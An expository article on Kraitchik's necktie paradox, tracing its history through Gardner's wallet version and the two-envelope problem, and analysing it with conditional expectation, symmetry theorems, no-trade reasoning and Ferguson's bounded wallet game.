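# Kraitchik's necktie paradox: a bet that seems to favour both sides

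## The bet, and Kraitchik's own answer to it

The necktie paradox is a puzzle in probability theory about a bet that seems to favour both of the people who make it. Two men compare their neckties, and the owner of the more valuable tie has to give it to the other man. Each man thinks the bet favours him, because he can lose only the tie he is wearing, but if he wins he gets a better one. They cannot both be right, since whatever one man gains the other loses.

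The puzzle comes from Maurice Kraitchik (1882–1957), a Belgian mathematician born in Minsk who worked on number theory and wrote popular books of mathematical games. Later writers replaced the ties with money. In the late 1980s the puzzle led to the two-envelope problem, in which a similar argument seems to give a person holding one sealed envelope a reason to swap it for another.

### The wager in Kraitchik's words

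The economist Barry Nalebuff reprinted Kraitchik's short original passage in *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener* (1989). Two people each claim to have the finer necktie. They call in a third person to decide, and the winner must give his tie to the loser as a consolation. Each contestant knows what his own tie is worth and reasons, "I may lose it, but I may also win a better one". He concludes that the game is to his advantage, and Kraitchik asks how it can be to the advantage of both.

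Neither contestant mentions a probability. Later writers added one, and the bettor now usually argues that he is equally likely to win or lose, and would win more than he would lose, so the bet favours him. The probability matters because a lottery ticket also offers a chance of winning more than it costs, and that alone does not make it a good buy.

In many retellings the ties are Christmas presents from the men's wives. Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, tells it this way, has the men ask their wives which tie cost more, and credits the story to the 1953 edition of Kraitchik's book. The passage that Nalebuff quotes mentions neither wives nor Christmas. Both appear in Martin Gardner (1988), *Hexaflexagons and Other Mathematical Diversions*, a reissue of the first collection (1959) of his columns for *Scientific American*. In Gardner's version, the reader and a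 friend called Jones are each wearing a tie that his wife gave him for Christmas, and they settle their argument by checking the prices at the shop.

Gardner's version almost certainly dates from his January 1958 column. It appears in the chapter "Fallacies", and a reader's telegram about another fallacy in that chapter refers to the magazine's January issue. The January 1957 column was on magic squares, and the collection includes nothing from after 1958. The neckties are in the body of the chapter, not in the addendum, where Gardner dealt with readers' letters. The presents are therefore probably his own addition, which later writers attributed to Kraitchik.

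Accounts of the puzzle's date also vary. Gill dates it to 1953 but says he does not know whether the 1940s edition included it. *Why do we change whatever amount we found in the first envelope* (2014) gives 1953 only as the latest possible date. But Nalebuff quotes the passage from *Mathematical Recreations*, which he dates to 1942, and Tyler (2014), in *The Two-Envelope Problem*, cites page 133 of the 1942 book. ProofWiki's page on *Mathematical Recreations* confirms the year and gives the publisher as W. W. Norton of New York. Wapner, in *Envelope Please*, cites pages 133–134 of the 1953 edition, so the passage apparently appeared in the same place in both editions.

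The puzzle may be older than 1942, though that is the earliest date supported by evidence. The French computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye says in *Paradoxes* that Kraitchik invented it in the 1930s, but gives no source. Wapner describes *Mathematical Recreations* as the English-language edition of Kraitchik's French book *La mathématique des jeux*, which appeared in 1930. If the two books matched closely, the puzzle would date back to 1930, but none of these writers quotes it from the French book or cites a page there. Kraitchik could also have printed it in *Sphinx*, a magazine of recreational mathematics that he edited from 1931 to 1939.

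### Why the bet cannot favour both men

To say that a bet favours someone is to make a claim about its expected value, which is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Delahaye compares the bettor's position to that of a man who loses one euro half the time and wins two euros half the time. The expected value of that is

½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = +0.50,

or a gain of fifty cents per round on average. A man who plays many rounds will probably come out ahead by about that much each time, although he loses half of them.

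Let A's tie be worth *a* and B's tie be worth *b*. If *b* is larger, A gains *b* and B loses *b*. If *a* is larger, A loses *a* and B gains *a*. If the ties are worth the same, neither man gains or loses anything. The two results always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. The two men's expected values therefore also add up to zero, provided they are finite and calculated with the same probabilities. In *The Wallet Paradox Revisited*, Carroll, Jones and Rykken (2001) state the general rule that no two-person zero-sum game can be advantageous to both players.

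The proviso about probabilities is needed because two racegoers who disagree about the horses can bet against each other and both expect a profit, without any paradox. Kraitchik's contestants have no such disagreement, but each knows the worth of his own tie, which the other does not.

Mathematicians handle that kind of knowledge with conditional probability, which is a probability worked out supposing that some fact is known. The chance that B's tie is the better one may be one half before anybody has looked at a tie, but it may be different supposing that A's tie is worth 20 dollars. A conditional expectation is an expected value worked out in the same way, such as A's average gain or loss supposing that his tie is worth 20 dollars. Nobody has to look at a price tag to calculate this. As Gill points out about the envelopes, a player can imagine each amount he might find and work out what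 he would expect in that case. If the expectation were favourable for every amount, he could accept without looking.

The bettor's argument is troublesome because it doesn't depend on what his tie is worth. If it is sound for a man with a 20-dollar tie, it is also sound for a man with a 5-dollar or 100-dollar tie, so his conditional expectation would be positive whatever the tie was worth. Averaged over all possible values, A's expected value would then be positive before anyone had looked. By the same reasoning B's would be positive too, and the two could not add up to zero.

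Because the wager is zero-sum, it cannot favour both men, but it can favour one of them. If A is known to buy expensive ties and B cheap ones, it favours B. The bet is fair if the two values form a symmetric pair, meaning that their joint probabilities stay the same when the two are exchanged. For example, A having a 10-dollar tie and B a 30-dollar one must be exactly as likely as the reverse. The values need not be independent, so they could belong to two brothers who always shop together. With a symmetric pair, A and B are in the same position, so their expected gains are equal. Since these gains add up to zero, both are zero.

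### Pennies in purses

Nalebuff complains that the original necktie version of the puzzle depends too heavily on a tie having an objective value. Suppose that each man has an even chance of winning, and that one of them values his own tie at 10 dollars but the other man's at only 6, even when the judge has declared it the finer one. The expected value of the bet to him is then ½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −2 dollars. If both men feel this way about each other's ties, the bet is bad for both.

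The bet can also favour both men. If each secretly prefers the other's tie, valuing it at 16 dollars and his own at 10, the wager is worth ½ × 16 − ½ × 10 = +3 dollars to each of them. Both are right to accept, and there is no paradox, because a tie can be worth more to the man who wins it than to the man who loses it, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Gill rules this out by assuming that both men prefer the more expensive tie. Delahaye has the men measure the lengths of their ties instead of using a judge, but this doesn't make a long tie worth more than a short one to the man who wins it.

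Kraitchik also offered a version with money, which avoids the difficulty. Two people compare the number of pennies in their purses. Whoever has more must give them all to the other, and if the numbers are equal, neither pays. His answer to the puzzle uses this version and assumes that neither purse holds more than *x* pennies and that all the combinations are equally probable. For *x*, he suggests the total minted to date. He then compares A's possible gains with A's possible losses.

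With a limit of three pennies the whole calculation fits into a small table. Each entry is what player A gains or loses.

| | B has 1 penny | B has 2 pennies | B has 3 pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A has 1 penny** | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| **A has 2 pennies** | −2 | 0 | +3 |
| **A has 3 pennies** | −3 | −3 | 0 |

A wins in three of the nine cases, loses in three, and breaks even in three. The gains are 2, 3 and 3, and the losses are the same, so the nine entries add up to zero. A's expected value is therefore zero, and so is B's.

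The gains and losses cancel whatever the limit is. Each entry above the diagonal is matched by one below it, for the case where the two men have exchanged purses, with the same size and the opposite sign. For a limit of *x* pennies, the gains and the losses each add up to *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)/3, which is 333,300 when the limit is 100.

Kraitchik did not need to assume that all the cases are equally likely. Suppose that small sums are more common than large ones, so that half of all purses hold one penny, a third hold two and a sixth hold three, and that the two men's purses are independent. The nine cases are then far from equally likely. But the chance that A has one penny and B has three is ½ × ⅙ = 1/12, and the chance of the reverse is also 1/12, so A's gain of 3 in the first case still cancels his loss of 3 in the second. The bet is fair whenever swapping the two men's amounts leaves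 the probability unchanged, as long as the expected values are finite.

Kraitchik's answer therefore shows that the bet is fair, but his remarks about probability are odder. He first says that the conditions are symmetrical for the two contestants, so each has a probability of one half of winning. (In the penny game this is strictly true only if the purses cannot be equal.) He then qualifies this, writing that probability is not an objectively given fact but depends on what a person knows of the circumstances, and that in the present case "it is wise not to try to estimate the probability".

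The advice conflicts with the calculation that follows it, because treating all the combinations as equally probable is a way of estimating the probability. The calculation also doesn't answer the contestants' reasoning. The table averages over every purse that A might have brought, but the man in the puzzle knows what he has. If he has two pennies, he is on the middle row, where his conditional expectation is (−2 + 0 + 3)/3, a gain of a third of a penny. He may well ask why it should matter to him that the other rows bring the total back to zero. Kraitchik's remark that probability depends on knowledge is a promising start on an answer, but he doesn't develop it.

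Nalebuff calls Kraitchik's solution "less than satisfactory", and Wapner doesn't find a satisfactory resolution in it either. Writing about the two-envelope problem, Gill explains that a sound proof that the tempting option brings no gain isn't enough, because the task is to say what is wrong with the argument that it does.

### Gardner's wallets

In 1958 Gardner presented the necktie paradox as one of seven fallacies, all of which he left unexplained for readers to work out. He told them in the addendum to the chapter that Kraitchik's book "fully discussed" this one.

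He came back to the puzzle in *Aha! Gotcha*, a book that Gill dates to 1982 and *Pradham ’13 on Wallet Paradox* dates to 1981. This version replaced the purses with wallets, and much of the later mathematical literature uses it. Two equally rich people compare the amounts of money in their wallets. Whoever has less receives everything in the other's wallet, and nothing happens if the amounts are equal. Each can reason that the most he could lose is the amount he has, and that if he wins he will win more than that, so the game favours him.

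Gardner replaced the ties with wallets and made one other change. His players do not know how much is in either wallet, including their own, whereas Kraitchik's contestant knows what his tie is worth. When one of Gardner's players says that he has the amount *A*, he means a sum he has not counted.

By this time Gardner had also changed his mind about Kraitchik's discussion. In a passage that Nalebuff quotes, Gardner regrets that the discussion does not explain what is wrong with the two players' reasoning, and admits that he has found no simple way to explain it either. He writes that "Kraitchik is no help" and that he knows of no other reference to the game. Nalebuff thought the fault could be identified, and hoped his own column would leave nobody in doubt about it.

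## Where the bettor's argument goes wrong

The bettor's argument makes three claims:

1. I am as likely to win as to lose.
2. If I lose, I lose the value of my tie.
3. If I win, I gain more than the value of my tie.

The argument goes wrong because "the value of my tie" can mean either a particular sum that the bettor knows, such as 20 dollars, or whatever his tie turns out to be worth, which he doesn't know. If he means a particular sum, he is not, in general, as likely to win as to lose. If he means the unknown sum, the chances can be equal, but on average his tie is worth more when he loses it than when he wins.

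### If he knows what his tie is worth

Kraitchik's contestant knows the value of his tie, *a*. Both his claims about the stakes are true, because he will either lose *a* or gain a tie worth more than *a*. But his chance of winning falls as *a* rises, from almost certain if his tie is the cheapest in town to almost zero if it is the most expensive.

Delahaye gives this answer for his version, in which the man with the longer tie loses it. He supposes the bettor's tie is one metre long, and that 55% of the ties on sale are longer and 45% are shorter. The bettor then has a 55% chance of winning more than a metre of tie and a 45% chance of losing one metre. His expected gain is more than ten centimetres, so he should accept. With the percentages reversed, the bet would favour him only if the longer ties averaged more than about 1.22 metres.

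Kraitchik's penny game shows how the expected gain changes with *a*. Suppose that the two purses are independent and that each is equally likely to hold any number of pennies from 1 to 10. A man with *a* pennies has one chance in ten of winning each of the larger amounts, which add up to 55 − *a*(*a* + 1)/2. He has *a* − 1 chances in ten of losing his own *a* pennies. His expected gain is therefore

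[55 − *a*(*a* + 1)/2 − *a*(*a* − 1)]/10 = [55 − (3*a*² − *a*)/2]/10.

| Pennies in his purse | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | +5.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +5.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | +4.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +3.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +2.0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −3.7 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | −9.0 |

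The ten expected gains add up to zero. A man with six pennies or fewer is right to like the bet, though not for the reason he gives. With exactly six, he is more likely to lose than to win, but the purses he could win hold 8.5 pennies on average, so his expected gain is 0.4 × 8.5 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.4 pennies.

Both men can even be right that the game favours them. If one has two pennies and the other has five, their expected gains are +5.0 and +2.0 pennies, provided that neither can refuse to play. This is consistent with the game being zero-sum because each man calculates his expected gain from different information, the amount in his own purse.

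Delahaye blames the mistake on the principle of indifference, the rule that cases are equally probable when there is no information to separate them. To show that the rule is unreliable, he asks for the probability that a letter chosen at random is an A. If the 26 letters are equally probable, the answer is 1/26. If vowels and consonants are equally probable as groups, and so are the six vowels (he includes Y), the answer is 1/12. If each occurrence of a letter in printed French texts is equally probable, the answer is about 1/15. He concludes that there is too little information in the necktie problem to reason about probabilities at all.

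That conclusion goes too far, because the players in the penny game know all the probabilities, and a man who claimed his chances were equal whatever he held would still be wrong. The bettor's mistake is to ignore what he can infer from the amount he holds. Nalebuff identifies the same mistake in his discussion of the two envelopes. He credits the statistician Sandy Zabell with the explanation and Steven Lippman with being the first of his readers to send it in.

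Delahaye also grants that if both ties were picked at random after the men had agreed to bet, each man would have an even chance. But either man could still argue that he would lose his tie or win a better one, so this argument needs a different answer.

### If he does not know

In Gardner's wallet game, neither player has counted his money. If each purse again holds 1 to 10 pennies, the two amounts differ in 90 equally likely cases. Player A wins in 45 of them and loses in 45, so he is right that he has an equal chance of winning and losing.

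Over all 90 cases, his purse holds 5.5 pennies on average. But it averages 7.33 pennies in the cases where he loses it, and only 3.67 in the cases where he wins. The purse he wins from the other man also averages 7.33. His expected gain is therefore

½ × 7.33 − ½ × 7.33 = 0.

When the bettor wins, he gains a tie worth more than his own, but his own tie is worth less on average in those cases than in the cases where he loses it.

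A shorter example comes from a Wikipedia text reproduced by EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Each man is equally likely to have a 20-dollar tie or a 40-dollar one, which gives four equally likely outcomes. In two, the ties are worth the same and nothing happens. In the third, the first man loses a 40-dollar tie, and in the fourth he wins one. His possible loss and gain are therefore both 40 dollars, although his argument calls the loss "the value of my tie" and the gain "more than the value of my tie".

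Gill credits the clearest statement of this diagnosis to the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Josh Dever, who applied it to the two envelopes in 2008. They illustrate it with an envelope that is equally likely to contain 1, 2, 10 or 20 dollars. One wager pays double the contents if the envelope holds 1 or 2 dollars, and just the contents if it holds 10 or 20. The other pays double for 10 or 20 and just the contents for 1 or 2. The first wager is worth 9 dollars on average and the second 15.75, because doubling a large sum adds more than doubling a small one. Yet if *X* stands for the contents, both wagers seem to offer an even chance of *X* or 2*X*, and so to be worth 1.5*X*.

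They propose a rule to prevent this kind of mistake. A letter may stand for an unknown amount in an expected-value calculation only if the amount has the same expected value in each case the calculation distinguishes. (The payoffs must also be linear, so they can multiply the amount by a constant or add a constant to it, but not square it, for example.) The bettor breaks the rule because his purse averages 7.33 pennies when he loses and 3.67 when he wins. He could follow it by letting *M* stand for the amount in the fuller purse, which averages 7.33 whether he wins or loses. His expected gain is then ½*M* − ½*M*, which is zero.

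Schwitzgebel and Dever think that banning such letters altogether, though simpler, would rule out sensible calculations. They imagine a mugger who is about to rob Mary when someone else comes round the corner, equally likely to be Terri, who carries half as much as Mary on average, or Geri, who carries twice as much. The mugger can expect to get 1.25 times as much from the newcomer as from Mary. This calculation works as long as Mary's expected amount doesn't depend on who is coming. A stricter rule by Jackson and Oppy would instead require the two chances to be equal for every sum that Mary might have.

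### Gains measured in ties

The bettor could reply that he meant to measure his gains and losses in units of his own tie's value, not in dollars. He would then lose one unit or win more than one, and his calculation would be correct. In the example with 20-dollar and 40-dollar ties, he has a one-in-four chance of gaining 200% of his tie's value and a one-in-four chance of losing 100% of it. On average he gains 25%, and so does the other man. In the penny game with purses of 1 to 10, each man gains about 84% of his own purse on average, although his average gain in pennies is zero.

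One of Nalebuff's readers, Lawrence Waldman, defended the envelope argument by saying that both players gain in percentage terms. Nalebuff accepted the arithmetic for players who haven't looked at their money. Players make the larger percentage gains on the smaller sums, so both can have a positive average percentage gain even though the game is zero-sum.

But a percentage gain of this kind is no reason to bet. Ackermans (2025) makes this point about the envelopes in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*. The ratio between two amounts can average more than 1 even when the amounts themselves have the same average, so choosing the option with the better average ratio is an invalid rule. The bettor's unit is worth 20 dollars when he wins and 40 dollars when he loses, so an average gain in percentage terms need not be a gain in dollars.

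### Why the argument must fail for every symmetric pair

A worked example doesn't prove that the same thing happens with other purses. Gill thinks writers on these puzzles have too often explained them by calculating one case, and that this leaves later writers feeling that nobody has really solved them. Two general results go beyond the single case.

The first concerns the expected gain. If *A* and *B* are a symmetric pair of amounts with a finite mean, the bet is fair, so player A's overall expected gain is zero. This overall figure is also the average of his conditional expectations, each weighted by the probability of the amount in question:

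Σ P(*A* = *a*) × E(gain | *A* = *a*) = 0.

The terms cannot all be positive. If the bet favours him at some amounts, it must be against him at others.

The unfavourable amounts may be very rare, however. Suppose that two brothers always buy ties whose prices differ by one dollar, from 1 and 2 dollars up to 99 and 100. All 99 pairs are equally likely, and the brothers toss a coin for who gets which tie. A brother with a 43-dollar tie knows that the other's cost 42 or 44 dollars, with equal probability. He will lose 43 dollars or win 44, so his expected gain is 50 cents. The bettor's argument is perfectly sound for him, and for a brother with a tie at any price from 2 to 99 dollars. A brother with the 1-dollar tie is sure to win 2 dollars. Only the 100-dollar tie is bad news, and a given brother has it in just one of the 198 possible cases. But he then loses 100 dollars, which is exactly what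 he gains in total over the other 197. (Nalebuff describes a similar game with consecutive numbers on cards, which the economist Andrew Postlewaite sent him.)

The other result is a theorem of Gill's about the chances. It applies to any symmetric pair in which the two amounts are never equal, and it states that a man's own amount cannot be independent of whether it is the larger one. The proof is short if the means are finite:

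1. In every case where *A* is larger than *B*, *A* is of course the greater amount. So the average of *A* in those cases is greater than the average of *B* in those cases.
2. By symmetry, the average of *B* when *A* is larger equals the average of *A* when *B* is larger.
3. So the average of *A* is greater when *A* is the larger amount than when it is the smaller one. *A* therefore depends on which of the two is larger.

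If the means are infinite, the proof first replaces each amount with an increasing function of it that stays within fixed limits, such as its arctangent. This doesn't change which amount is larger, so the same steps apply.

If a man's amount depends on whether it is the larger one, then the chance that it is the larger one depends on the amount, and cannot be one half for every amount. Step 3 of the proof therefore shows where both kinds of bettor go wrong. The one who doesn't know his amount treats it as the same, on average, whether he wins or loses, and the one who knows it claims an even chance at every amount. The brothers come as close as they can to being an exception. Their chances are even at every price from 2 to 99 dollars, but not at 1 or 100, and a brother's tie is worth 51 dollars on average when he loses and 50 when he wins.

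Gill warns that a man's chance of winning does not always fall steadily as his amount rises. For example, if the two purses hold either 1 and 2 pennies or 3 and 4, a man with 2 pennies is certain to lose and a man with 3 is certain to win. However, Gill proves that, for any cut-off, a man's average chance of winning is at least one half if his amount is below it, and at most one half otherwise.

Samet, Samet and Schmeidler (2003), in *One Observation behind Two-Envelope Puzzles*, prove a related result that does not need symmetry. Unless it is certain in advance which amount is larger, at least one of the amounts, though not necessarily both, must carry some information about which is larger. For example, if one man always carries five pennies and the other carries either one or ten, the second can tell who has more by looking in his own purse, while the first learns nothing from his.

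This point is still easy to get wrong. Silver (2026) writes in *Beyond Popular Science* that in symmetric versions of the envelope problem "observing one amount provides zero information about which envelope contains more". By Gill's theorem, this is false for every proper probability distribution.

### Is there a single faulty step?

Many writers have identified a faulty step in the bettor's argument. Delahaye and Nalebuff reject the claim that winning and losing are equally likely, and the online encyclopedia MathWorld gives the same explanation for the two-envelope paradox. Schwitzgebel and Dever accept that claim but object to using one letter for amounts that have different averages.

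Gill argues that there is no single faulty step. The person making the envelope argument is averaging over two cases, and either his probabilities or his amounts are wrong. Nobody can tell which, because he hasn't said what he is trying to calculate. Gill says statisticians usually assume he means a conditional expectation, given the amount in his own envelope, while philosophers more often assume an ordinary expected value. Gill finds the philosophers' reading far-fetched, though he admits it is common among laypeople.

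Ackermans replies that we can still examine an informal argument properly by writing each version in formal probability theory and finding its fault. In one version, which fits Gardner's wallets well, the player treats the sum in his own envelope as fixed, though he doesn't know it, and considers only whether the other envelope holds more or less. Ackermans accepts the calculation but says the player shouldn't base his decision on it, because it leaves out his uncertainty about his own sum. Ackermans and Gill disagree less than they seem to, since both find different faults in different versions.

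Pawitan and Lee (2017), in *Wallet Game*, point out that a small change to the rules can make the game seem unfavourable instead, even though it stays fair. One such change is to have the poorer man pay the richer one. Each player can then reason that he will either lose all he has or win less than that. (With purses of 1 to 10 pennies and no draw, his average loss and his average win are both 3.67 pennies.) They explain the puzzle using likelihood, a statistical measure of how well a hypothesis accounts for what has been observed. They think an extended form of likelihood is needed to describe uncertainty about something that chance has already settled but nobody has yet seen, such as the money in a closed wallet. This puzzle doesn't seem to need that extension, because once the players have a prior, ordinary conditional probability gives a consistent answer for every purse.

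Gill is right that the bare argument has no single fault, but the details of the story often determine which fault matters. A man who has seen his tie's price tag knows what he would lose, so his mistake can only be about the chances. Silver misses this in his main explanation. His player has opened an envelope and found 100 dollars, but Silver blames the argument for using *x* as the smaller amount in one place and the larger in another. The player's *x* is 100 dollars in both places, and he has no reason to think that 50 and 200 dollars are equally likely in the other envelope. Silver does correct the probabilities in the mathematical notes at the end of the chapter.

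The mistake is harder to identify in Gardner's version. The players' chances are equal, but each reasons about his uncounted money as if he knew the amount. That may be why Gardner found no simple way to explain it.

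## The wallet game when players can refuse the bet or choose what to carry

In the penny game with purses of 1 to 10, a man with five pennies expects to gain two, but only because the other man has to play whatever he holds. If each man may look in his purse and then refuse the bet, a man with many pennies will usually refuse, so the men willing to bet will tend to have few.

### Refusing the bet

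Suppose each man looks in his own wallet and privately decides whether to bet, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept. At first, each assumes that the other will accept whatever he is carrying. A man's expected gain is then positive if he has six pennies or fewer and negative if he has more, in which case he refuses.

That removes the best prizes, so a man with four pennies can now win only a purse of 5 or 6, but he can still lose his four pennies to a man with 1, 2 or 3. Over the ten equally likely purses, his gains and losses come to 5 + 6 − 3 × 4 = −1, so his expected gain is −0.1 pennies and he should refuse too. The table gives the sums for each round.

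| Pennies in his purse | If the other man accepts with 1 to 6 | If the other man accepts with 1 to 3 | If the other man accepts with 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/10 = +2.0 | (2 + 3)/10 = +0.5 | 2/10 = +0.2 |
| 2 | (3 + 4 + 5 + 6 − 2)/10 = +1.6 | (3 − 2)/10 = +0.1 | −2/10 = −0.2 |
| 3 | (4 + 5 + 6 − 6)/10 = +0.9 | −6/10 = −0.6 | already refuses |
| 4 | (5 + 6 − 12)/10 = −0.1 | already refuses | already refuses |
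| 5 | (6 − 20)/10 = −1.4 | already refuses | already refuses |
| 6 | −30/10 = −3.0 | already refuses | already refuses |

Men with 4, 5 or 6 pennies drop out first, then men with 3, then men with 2. Only men with one penny still accept the bet, and when two of them play, their purses are equal, so no money changes hands.

The first step assumes that the other man accepts whatever he is carrying. A man with seven pennies would be glad to bet if he thought only men with eight or more were accepting. But the argument also works from the top down, without that assumption. A man with ten pennies can never win, so he has no reason to accept. If he refuses, a man with nine can never win either, and so on down to two. This version takes nine steps instead of four, but it uses no probabilities.

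Nalebuff reports a top-down argument of this kind about envelopes from Edward Norton, a graduate student at MIT, and credits the technique to the economist Hal Varian. An arbitrator puts money in Ali's envelope, then tosses a coin to decide whether Baba's gets twice as much or half as much. Suppose that Ali's envelope never holds more than 80 dollars. If Baba finds more than 40, Ali cannot have twice his amount, so she must have half, and he refuses to trade. Ali should then refuse with anything over 20 dollars, because if Baba had twice as much he would have over 40 and would refuse. Baba should therefore refuse with anything over 10, and the limit keeps halving. Several of Nalebuff's readers had noticed that a maximum makes some trades unattractive, but he gave full credit only for showing that the two never trade.

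He adds that they needn't agree on the maximum. If one thinks it is 1,000 dollars and the other 3,000, he writes, both agree that the amount is below 1,000. That is a slip, since the second person doesn't believe it. But both believe that the amount is below 3,000, and the argument can start from that figure if each knows that the other believes it.

### Why talking about the bet ends it

The same thing happens with bets in general. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, note that two people who give an event different probabilities can always design a bet that offers both a positive expected value. But a person willing to accept a bet reveals something about what he knows. They model a discussion in which the two people repeatedly say whether they find the bet acceptable. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this discussion reveals enough to make the bet unacceptable.

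Suppose one man has three pennies and the other two. They ask each other whether they want to bet. Both say yes, so each learns that the other has at most six. They ask again, both say yes, and each learns that the other has at most three. The man with three pennies now knows that he cannot win, so he calls the bet off.

The bet cannot favour both men at every amount, because it would then favour both before they looked, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Nalebuff credits that argument to Geanakoplos, and a similar one rules out bets that the men accept only with some amounts. Each man refuses if he expects to lose, so his average gain over all the cases in which both accept is at least zero. Since the game is zero-sum, both averages must be exactly zero, and neither man can expect a positive gain from any amount with which he accepts. A man holding the smallest amount with which either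 accepts can't lose, so if his expected gain is zero he can't win either. The argument works without a maximum, as long as the expected values are finite.

Nalebuff also rejects the argument that Baba, seeing that Ali expects to gain 25% by trading, must expect to lose 25% himself. Ali's figure assumes that Baba always agrees to trade, but he is still deciding whether to agree.

### What the players have to know about each other

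Geanakoplos and Sebenius assume that the two people share a prior. Without a shared prior, each man might believe that the other is much richer, and both could accept the bet.

They also assume that each person's information partition, the set of situations he can tell apart, is common knowledge. In the penny game there are 100 possible pairs of purses, and a man who looks in his own narrows them down to ten. Geanakoplos (1992), in *Common Knowledge*, defines something as common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

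The round-by-round argument also works only if the players' reasoning is common knowledge, or at least if each player is sure of several steps of it. The man with four pennies refuses because he expects men with seven or more to refuse. His expected loss from accepting is so small that he would break even if just one in seven of the men with exactly seven pennies accepted by mistake. The man with two pennies has to be sure of four successive steps.

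The chain can be much longer. For the two brothers whose ties always differ by one dollar, up to a maximum of 100, the bet looks favourable at every price except 100. If they may refuse, the brother with the 100-dollar tie does so. A brother with a 99-dollar tie can then play only against a 98-dollar tie, and would lose, so he refuses too. The refusals spread down one dollar at a time, reaching the 43-dollar tie at the 58th step. Real brothers are very unlikely to reason that far, or to expect each other to. But the brother with the 43-dollar tie has little to gain by ignoring the argument. He stands to win 44 dollars or lose 43, so he profits only if a brother with a 44-dollar tie is at least 98% as likely to accept as one with a 42-dollar tie.

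Experiments suggest that people stop reasoning after a step or two. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention*, had pairs of people play betting games with three equally likely states, A, B and C. The first player learned only whether the state was C, and the second only whether it was A. If either refused the bet, both received a fixed sum. In one game the fixed sum was 10, and the second player would get nothing by betting in state A. When the first player knew only that the state was A or B, he should have realised that the second would refuse in A. The bet could then happen only in B, where it paid the first player less than 10.

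Players used a mouse to open boxes on a screen that hid the payoffs, so the experimenters could see who had looked at the other player's payoffs. When a situation required one inference from those payoffs, people made the choice that game theory predicts about half the time. When it required two, they did so about a quarter of the time. Only 12% of the players usually both looked at the necessary payoffs and chose as predicted, and they did not earn the most, because they overestimated how much their opponents reasoned. Three earlier experiments that Brocas and colleagues review also found a good deal of betting that theory rules out, and surprisingly little learning over many rounds.

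These were not wallet games, and in some of them the players were right to bet, but they still make it doubtful that the refusals would continue all the way down to one penny. A man with six pennies should refuse the bet if he thinks the other man has worked out even the first step, while a man with two pennies might reasonably accept.

### Choosing what to carry

In another variation, nobody can refuse the bet, but each player decides how much to carry. Without restrictions, each would carry nothing, since a player with an empty wallet can win but never lose. Mathematicians therefore require both players to carry the same amount on average. Each player's strategy is a probability distribution with that mean, and he draws the amount he carries from it at random, independently of the other player.

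Pradham, in *Remark on The Wallet Paradox*, a note based on a student talk at Williams College, compares three strategies with a mean of 10 dollars. The steady player always carries 10. The even player carries 7.50 or 12.50 with equal chances. The lopsided player carries 7.50 with a chance of two thirds and 15 with a chance of one third. They beat one another in a circle:

- Steady beats even by 1.25 dollars on average. He wins 12.50 half the time and loses 10 half the time: ½ × 12.50 − ½ × 10 = 1.25.
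- Even beats lopsided by 0.83. He wins 15 whenever the lopsided player carries it, and loses 12.50 when he has that and the other has 7.50, which also happens a third of the time: ⅓ × 15 − ⅓ × 12.50 = 0.83.
- Lopsided beats steady by 1.67. He wins 10 two thirds of the time and loses 15 the rest of the time: ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 15 = 1.67.

A game with a circle like this can still have a best way to play. Rock-paper-scissors has a circle too, but a player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even against anyone. Similarly, a player who picks the steady, even and lopsided strategies at random with chances of 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 breaks even against all three. But this mixture loses to a rival who carries 5 dollars in 198 games out of 199 and 1,000 dollars in the other one, which also averages 10. He wins 10 dollars on average in each of the 198 games and loses 1,000 in the other, a gain of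 980/199, or about 4.92 dollars per game. He does equally well against each of the three strategies alone.

Carroll and colleagues showed that the wallet game has no value. The value of a zero-sum game is the average result that each player can secure by choosing a suitable strategy, whatever the other does. In a game of chance with symmetrical rules, like this one, a value would have to be zero, so having no value means that every strategy loses on average to some other strategy with the same mean.

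The rival with the 1,000 dollars shows how to find the strategy that wins. Suppose the mean is 1 dollar, and the rival almost always carries a small sum *c* but very rarely an enormous one. His average has to be 1, so the enormous sums cost him about 1 − *c* per game. In the other games he wins whatever his opponent is carrying, which averages 1, except when the opponent has *c* or less. If those exceptions cost him nothing, he would be ahead by about *c* per game. They cost him less than that if *c* is small enough, because his opponent can't have an empty wallet every time.

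### A limit on the wallet

This trick needs enormous sums, so a limit on what a wallet can hold might prevent it. The mathematician Thomas Ferguson set this as an exercise, *The Wallet Game*, in which the mean amount carried is 1 and no wallet may hold more than *b*. With the limit, the game has a value of zero, and there is a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent.

To find it, Ferguson looks for a probability density *f*, a curve whose area over any range of sums is the chance of carrying a sum in that range. Let *F*(*y*) be the player's chance of carrying less than *y*, and let Φ(*y*) be the part of his average that comes from those smaller sums. Against a rival who carries exactly *y*, he wins *y* with probability *F*(*y*) and otherwise loses what he has, which costs him 1 − Φ(*y*) on average. His expected gain is

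*y* *F*(*y*) + Φ(*y*) − 1.

If this expression is a straight line in *y*, its average depends only on the rival's mean, which the rules fix at 1. The rival then gains nothing by rearranging his money. The slope of the expression is *F*(*y*) + 2*y* *f*(*y*), and for the slope to be constant,

3*f*(*y*) + 2*y* *f*′(*y*) = 0.

The solution is a constant times *y*^(−3/2). The probabilities must add up to 1 and the mean must also be 1, and together these conditions require the smallest sum to be 1/*b* if the largest is *b*. The density is therefore

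*f*(*y*) = √*b*/(2(*b* − 1)) × *y*^(−3/2), for *y* between 1/*b* and *b*.

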